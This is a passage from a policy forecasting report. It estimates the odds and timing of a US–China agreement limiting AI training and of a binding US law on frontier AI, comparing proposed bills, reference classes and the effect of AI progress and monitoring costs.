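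There is a good case for leaving out the safeguards agreements, because their durations run from before negotiations begin until after ratification and so cover more of the process than those of the other four classes. But this is the only class that deals mainly with inspections, which would probably be the hardest part of an agreement on training. It seems best to exclude the class from estimates of the time to signature and keep it as a warning about the time after signature. The analyst was optimistic about that later period, giving a 70% chance that within six months the agreement would be in force or governments would be mostly following it informally. Because informal compliance counts, this forecast is less demanding than a 70% chance of entry into force alone.

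The analyst then lowered the estimate from 4.5 years to about four, with a 90% range of two to eight, mainly because they expected frightened governments to negotiate faster than the governments in the reference classes. AI tools for finding compromises, along with researchers' preparatory work, also lowered the estimate. Two smaller adjustments raised it, because AI is somewhat harder to verify than nuclear weapons and because international agreements seem to have become rarer since the Cold War.

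The four years also start earlier than the 4.5 years. They are counted from when both policy elites and the public are highly worried about extreme risks from AI, while the averages are mostly counted from the opening of talks or a written proposal. The analyst expected only months to pass between these two starting points.

#### The chance of success

The analyst gave a 40% chance that serious talks with China would take place and eventually succeed, unless a catastrophe came first. The analyst assumed that elites and the public in the United States and China are already highly worried, and that at least ten full-time specialists are working mainly on getting an agreement. The analyst reached the 40% by multiplying a guessed 60% chance that the United States and its allies would agree on what they wanted by a guessed 70% chance that serious talks with China would follow.

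The analyst had roughly a lognormal curve in mind for the timing, with a long tail of slow cases. If 90% of its probability lies between two and eight years, its median is four years and about 25% of successes come within three years. The overall chance of a signed agreement within three years is therefore 40% × 25%, or about 10%. The same calculation gives 2% within two years, 20% within four and 33% within six.

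The result depends on several choices that a reasonable person could make differently:

| Change to the estimate | Share of successes within 3 years | Chance of an agreement within 3 years |
| --- | --- | --- |
| None | 25% | 10% |
| Median of 3.3 years, with the same relative spread | 41% | 16% |
| 90% range of 1 to 16 years | 37% | 15% |
| One extra year before talks open | 5% | 2% |
| Only 69% of the talks succeed | 25% | 7% |

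#### Objections to the estimate

One objection is that the reference classes contain only agreements that governments concluded. They leave out the fissile material cut-off treaty, for example, which still has no text after 33 years. This matters less because the classes are used only to estimate how long successful agreements take, and the 40% accounts for failures. But the 40% isn't based on past cases, because the analyst looked hard for data on how often proposed agreements succeed and found none.

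Konken and Lee's count of failed investment treaties fills part of that gap. The United States and Canada together completed 69% of the treaties they attempted. The analyst's 40% already includes success by definition, so multiplying it by 69% would double count. But if the 70% is the chance that talks open, which is how most people would estimate it, it should be multiplied by 69%, and the three-year chance is 7%. Even that may be too high, since investment treaties require much less of governments than an AI agreement would.

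The classes also overlap. SALT I, the first US–Soviet agreement on long-range nuclear weapons, falls into both of the first two, and the fifth class is a subset of the fourth. The analyst conceded that this overlap makes the data look less spread out than they are. The overlap has little effect on the average, because every class except the safeguards agreements has a mean between 2.9 and 3.9 years, and reweighting those four keeps the average in that range. A wider spread raises the short-term probability, as the table shows, because it allows for more very fast agreements as well as more very slow ones.

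A third objection, and the most damaging, is that the data leave out progress made before formal talks. The analyst conceded this too. The Arms Trade Treaty took 11 months from the opening of its conference but six and a half years from the start of the UN process, and governments have discussed autonomous weapons for 13 years without opening formal negotiations on a treaty. The analyst replied that alarmed governments wouldn't wait that long. The 1986 nuclear accident conventions support this, since experts were meeting within three months of Chernobyl. But those governments already had IAEA guidelines to work from, and no such text exists for limits on AI training. If the two governments took one year longer to open talks than the analyst assumed, the three-year chance would fall from 10% to 2%.

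The estimate of four years still looks reasonable next to the arms control treaties described earlier. Six of the nine that entered into force took less than three years to negotiate, but one of the six replaced an existing treaty and three went ahead without the countries that objected. A US–China agreement would have no existing treaty to replace and could not go ahead without either country. The Limited Test Ban Treaty and the INF Treaty also had no predecessor and needed the main rival's signature, and they took 4.8 and 6.0 years to negotiate.

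#### From a conditional forecast to a date

All of these percentages assume that the alarm already exists, which is uncertain. More than 1,300 employees of leading AI companies, including chief executives, were worried enough to sign *Pacing the Frontier*, a July 2026 statement asking the US government to support an international effort to develop the tools needed to pace automated AI development, according to the Office of Rep. Whitesides. *The strongest AI bills yet* (Hashim, Irwin and Ford, 2026) reports that a poll by the newsletter Transformer found that voters want the next president to back a slowdown in AI. But President Trump told the UN in September that he would resist attempts to rein in AI, and none of this evidence is about China. The analyst thought it about 70% likely that alarm among US elites would spread to their Chinese counterparts within a year.

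The next table gives the chance of a signed agreement by the end of 2030 under three sets of assumptions about when that alarm begins. The percentages in the middle columns are guesses, and the calculation assumes that the specialists are at work.

| View | Alarm in both countries by the start of 2027 | Begins by the start of 2028 | Begins by the start of 2029 | Agreement by end of 2030 |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
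| Sceptical | 5% | 10% | 15% | 2% |
| Middle | 20% | 20% | 15% | 6% |
| Alarmed | 50% | 25% | 10% | 13% |

The columns for later years add little because an agreement has less time to arrive. If alarm begins in early 2029, two years remain, and only one in twenty successful attempts produces an agreement that quickly.

Metaculus' latest probability that the United States and China will both be party to an AI treaty by 2030 was 16%, which is higher than all three results. A treaty that only required reporting or monitoring could count there, so a higher number makes sense, but probably not two or three times the middle estimate.

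The alarm is also hard to observe, for the same reasons that the Bristol report's forecast is hard to score. The formal opening of US–China talks on training limits would be a better signal, because it would have a date. If talks opened, a forecaster could replace the guesses about alarm with Konken and Lee's 69% and the 3.3-year median. The chance of a signature within the next three years would then be about 28%.

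### A binding US law on frontier AI

The milestone in this case is the President signing a statute that puts enforceable duties on developers of the most advanced AI models, often called frontier models. Executive orders and voluntary commitments don't count.

#### The three proposals

By early December 2026, members of Congress had put forward three serious proposals, according to Hashim and colleagues. Each would set up a regulator in the Commerce Department, create a system for evaluating advanced models, and let the government block dangerous ones. None would override stronger state laws.

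| | FRONTIER Act | MONITOR Act | SAFE AI Act |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Main sponsors | Rep. Trahan | Sen. Schiff | Reps. Beyer, Jacobs and Maloy |
| Stage | First version introduced 23 July 2026, since revised | Introduced 3 December 2026 | Discussion draft |
| Who evaluates models | Independent organisations | Independent organisations | Government staff inside the companies |
| Main control | No binding federal safety standards | Approval required before release | Government safety standards |
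| Republican backers | None on the revised version | None | One |

The SAFE AI Act is the strongest of the three. It would also let the regulator limit how fast a company's AI capabilities grow, and make developers liable when their models harm outsiders through actions the developers didn't intend. Its sponsors published an outline on 19 November and were still asking experts for comments on the text (Office of Rep. Sara Jacobs, *Jacobs, Maloy, Beyer Release Outline For Sweeping, Bipartisan AI Safety Legislation*, 2026). The date for the MONITOR Act comes from Schiff's press release, which Targeted News Service carried.

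The FRONTIER Act has the longest history. It grew out of the Great American AI Act, a 269-page discussion draft that Representative Jay Obernolte, a Republican, worked on with Trahan, a Democrat. The draft would have required large developers to publish safety frameworks and undergo yearly audits, with penalties of up to $1 million per violation per day, according to the Office of Rep. Lori Trahan's *Section-by-Section Summary* (2026). It would also have stopped states from adding their own duties on these subjects, and the summary names California's SB 53 and New York's RAISE Act as targets. The FRONTIER Act has six sponsors, three from each party, according to the Office of Rep. Jay Obernolte's *Obernolte, Trahan Introduce Bipartisan FRONTIER Act to Strengthen Oversight of Advanced AI* (2026).

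Preemption, the ban on new state duties, may be the hardest issue to settle. Bullock (2026), in *Congress Should Do Something*, called the Great American AI Act the best federal framework proposed for frontier AI safety, but judged it harmful overall as written because it preempts state laws. The revised FRONTIER Act doesn't ban stronger state laws, but it no longer has Obernolte's formal support, though Trahan says the two are still talking. If preemption is the reason it lost his support, a bill that can pass may need a compromise that neither version contains.

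#### The reset in January

These proposals have almost no chance of becoming law in the current Congress, which ends on 3 January 2027. The MONITOR Act would have had 31 days from its introduction to pass both chambers, and the SAFE AI Act wasn't yet a bill. The FRONTIER Act was still in committee in September, according to LegiScan's *FRONTIER Act* (2026). The only realistic route was for leaders to attach a proposal to a must-pass bill, and no source suggests they planned to.

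The sponsors will therefore have to start again in the next Congress, which runs until 3 January 2029. Democrats take control of Congress in January, but to pass a bill they will still need Republican votes in the Senate, and either the Republican President's signature or enough votes to override a veto.

#### Choosing reference classes for a federal law

The first reference class is AI bills in general. *A Framework for Federal AI Policy* cites a Brennan Center count of more than 150 AI-related bills in the 118th Congress, none of which became law. Le and colleagues found that 2.5% of such bills became law over six Congresses. That rate applies to a single bill, but several bills can carry the same idea. If ten frontier AI bills each had a 2.5% chance and their fates were independent, the chance that at least one became law would be 22%. They aren't independent, since the same leaders and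 the same president decide on all of them, so the true chance is somewhere between 2.5% and 22%.

A closer class is past efforts to put duties on technology companies. Schiff (2026) makes this comparison in *With AI Rapidly Evolving, Congress Cannot Afford to Sit on its Hands*, writing that Congress "failed on social media (and still are)". Three of the five technology efforts timed earlier belong to this class: the TAKE IT DOWN Act, the privacy bills and the Kids Online Safety Act. Together they had one success in 8.2 years of waiting, or in 19.4 years if the wait for privacy bills is counted from 2011. Assuming a constant hazard, an effort has a 10% to 22% chance of success in a two-year Congress. The one success, the TAKE IT DOWN Act, was the narrowest of the three, which is a reason to prefer the lower end.

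A third approach is to follow a bill through its stages. Committees seem willing to act on AI. Saxena (2026), in *11 AI Bills Cleared Committee this Summer*, reported that 11 had done so by mid-September, though none had reached the House floor. Volden and Wiseman report that between 31% and 47% of Senate bills that cleared committee in recent Congresses became law in some form, but many of those were uncontroversial. A contested bill under divided government should be less likely to become law.

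| Step, during 2027 and 2028 | Low | Middle | High |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| A binding frontier AI bill clears its first committee | 50% | 70% | 85% |
| It then becomes law, alone or inside another bill | 15% | 27% | 45% |
| Law signed by 3 January 2029 | 8% | 19% | 38% |

The middle estimate of about 19% is close to the top of the range for the second class and a little below Metaculus' 25% chance of a federal requirement for AI safety checks before 20 January 2029. If the following Congress had the same 19% chance, the chance of a law by January 2031 would be 34%. The 34% is a weaker guess, since the 2028 election could bring a different president and different majorities.

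A stricter milestone would be much less likely to be met. The revised FRONTIER Act might count as a binding law, but it wouldn't meet a milestone that required the government to set safety requirements, because it has no binding federal safety standards. California's governor vetoed SB 1047 before signing the less strict SB 53. If a federal law that passed had a one-in-three chance of being as strict as the MONITOR or SAFE AI Acts, the chance of such a law by January 2029 would be about 6%.

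#### When the duties would start

A law could start to apply more than a year after it is signed. The SAFE AI Act would give the Commerce Secretary emergency powers to halt a model almost immediately, but most of its measures would take effect only after 18 months. Hashim and colleagues call this delay the act's biggest problem. The first version of the FRONTIER Act depended on three new agency rules, each due within 180 days, including one to set minimum requirements for companies' safety frameworks.

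The table assumes that the sponsors reintroduce the bills on 3 January 2027. The first row uses 281 days, the average time from the introduction of the final bill to signature for the three technology laws described earlier. The second assumes that Congress acts in the rush at the end of its term.

| Date of signature | FRONTIER Act rules, if on time | Most SAFE AI Act duties |
| --- | --- | --- |
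| 11 October 2027 | April 2028 | April 2029 |
| 20 December 2028 | June 2029 | June 2030 |

The second row is more likely, given that 61% of the laws from the 118th Congress arrived in about its last twelve weeks. The FRONTIER Act dates are also optimistic, because agencies often miss such deadlines. Even if the President signed the law in October 2027, a rule that took four years, the average GAO found, would arrive in late 2031.

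For most SAFE AI Act duties to apply by the end of 2028, the President would have to sign the bill by the end of June 2027. If one success in twenty came that early, the chance of meeting that deadline would be about 1%. A 19% forecast for "a federal AI law by January 2029" is therefore compatible with near certainty that companies won't have to follow most of the SAFE AI Act, the strongest proposal, by then.

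#### What would change the estimate

A severe AI incident would change the forecast most. The middle estimate of 19% is consistent with a 20% chance of such an incident during 2027 and 2028, a 50% chance of a law if it happens, and an 11% chance if it doesn't. The 50% is a guess, set somewhat below the five in eight famous crises that led to a response within two years, because fast responses are overrepresented in that list. On these numbers, more than half of the 19% comes from the possibility of an incident, and the forecast should rise to 50% on the day one occurs.

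Smaller signals include Republican sponsors in the Senate, an endorsement from the President, and a decision to attach a bill to the annual defence bill. The President's support is possible. Hashim and colleagues note that the MONITOR Act would in effect put the administration's current approach into law. A committee vote would also help, but mainly if members of both parties supported the text. If a frontier AI bill cleared committee on a party-line vote in 2027, a forecaster should probably raise the estimate only from 19% to around 27%, the middle figure for that stage.

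### Is AI too different from past cases?

Some people expect these reference classes not to apply to AI at all. Some of their arguments imply that laws and agreements will arrive sooner and others that they will arrive later, so the forecast needs a separate adjustment for each.

#### Faster change

Rapid progress in AI can push governments to act sooner. Bullock describes a remarkable shift in the policy debate, most visibly among Trump administration officials, after Anthropic announced its Mythos model and the model's cyber capabilities in April 2026. Obernolte and Trahan introduced the FRONTIER Act less than four months later. *Congress moves at tech pace* notes that the bill came seven weeks after the Great American AI Act discussion draft, and calls that pace fast for Congress on any subject.

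Two members can introduce a bill whenever they like, so a quick introduction is weak evidence about the steps that need other people's agreement. By mid-September, Senators Hawley and Blumenthal were pressing congressional leaders for a vote on their own AI bill, according to Solender (2026), in *AI panic sparks rare bipartisan moment on Capitol Hill*. The same day, Stanciuc (2026), in *Sen. John Kennedy will introduce an AI kill switch bill on Wednesday*, reported that Congress had no timetable for a vote on any of three Senate proposals, which ranged from a shutdown requirement to a ban on superintelligence. Alarm had produced more proposals, but ten days later Nix (2026), in *The Fight to Rein In AI Is Dividing Washington*, found that lawmakers were under growing pressure and still agreed on little about what to do.

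Fast change can also make a law harder to write. In a release about the FRONTIER Act carried by Capitol Releases, Andrew Freedman of Fathom, which supports independent verification of AI, argued that fixed rules won't work because the technology moves faster than any law. The July version of the bill covered models trained with more than 10²⁶ operations and let officials raise that threshold by rule. The bill's summary lists no power to lower it, which officials might need if smaller training runs became dangerous.

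A forecaster who finds the argument for speed plausible but unproven can give it some weight while still relying on past cases. Suppose there is a 25% chance that governments would negotiate limits on AI training twice as fast as the 2023 analyst assumed, with a median of two years instead of four. If the chance of an agreement within three years of the alarm is 33% in the fast case and 10% otherwise, the combined estimate is about 16%. The increase from 10% is no larger than the effect of dropping the safeguards class.

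#### AI-assisted drafting

AI can already do some of the work that slows lawmaking, such as comparing and translating texts and checking them for legal errors. The AI Act gives a rough idea of how much time this might save. Its last stage, after the political deal, took 236 days. If better tools had cut this to the 81 days the Digital Omnibus needed, the law would have arrived 155 days sooner, a saving of 13% of the total time.

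Reaching agreement took most of the remaining time. The Pandemic Agreement is still incomplete because countries want different terms for sharing pathogens and vaccines, and drafting those terms faster wouldn't resolve the disagreement. AI might help negotiators find a compromise they had missed, as the 2023 analyst expected, but opponents can use the same tools to write objections and amendments. In Congress, where members introduce almost 20,000 measures every two years, easier drafting might mostly lower the share of measures that are completed.

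#### A shrinking window for verification

The third argument is that an agreement could become harder to reach the longer governments wait. *Agreements Have a Clock* (Gan, 2026) models a pause between a leading country and a follower that starts six months behind. Each side has a reason to advance in secret, so each needs enough time to detect secret work by the other and respond. Both countries' computing power keeps growing during the pause, so the longer the pause lasts, the faster a secret project can catch up.

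Gan's example assumes that computing power doubles every six months. The follower would need 12 months to catch up at the start of the pause, but only 5.7 months after two years. As the time to respond shrinks, both sides must pay for more monitoring, and after 18.9 months the monitoring costs more than the agreement is worth to them. If monitoring cost half as much, the agreement could last 31.8 months, and if it cost twice as much, the agreement wouldn't be worth starting. Joint safety research that both sides could verify would extend the original 18.9 months to 25.5.

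These numbers are illustrative and depend on assumed payoffs, so they aren't forecasts of how long a real pause would last. They also measure something different from the other durations in this section, since the 18.9 months run from the start of the pause, while the four-year estimate covers the time needed to negotiate one. Governments could therefore spend four years agreeing on terms that work for less than two. One scenario that Gan tests against the model, from the AI Futures Project, has a five-year pause from 2035 to 2040. A pause that long would need terms that tighten as computing power grows, or cheaper monitoring than Gan assumes.

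A slow negotiation could also make an agreement harder to reach. In Gan's model, a follower with as much computing power as the leader would catch up in 4.4 months instead of 12, and deterring it would take about 2.7 times as much monitoring. If China closed the gap in computing power during the talks, the two governments could need a more intrusive agreement than the one they first sought. The hazard of success, meaning the chance of reaching an agreement in a given period if none exists yet, would then fall over time even if political support stayed the same.

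Cheaper monitoring would counteract this. The 2023 analyst also thought it was extremely valuable to develop ways to monitor the use of computing power, since the agreement couldn't be enforced without them. A forecaster could therefore raise the 40% chance of success once there is a working, affordable method that both governments accept, even if talks haven't begun. Without one, the chance that alarm leads to a signed agreement is probably below 40%, however worried the two governments are.
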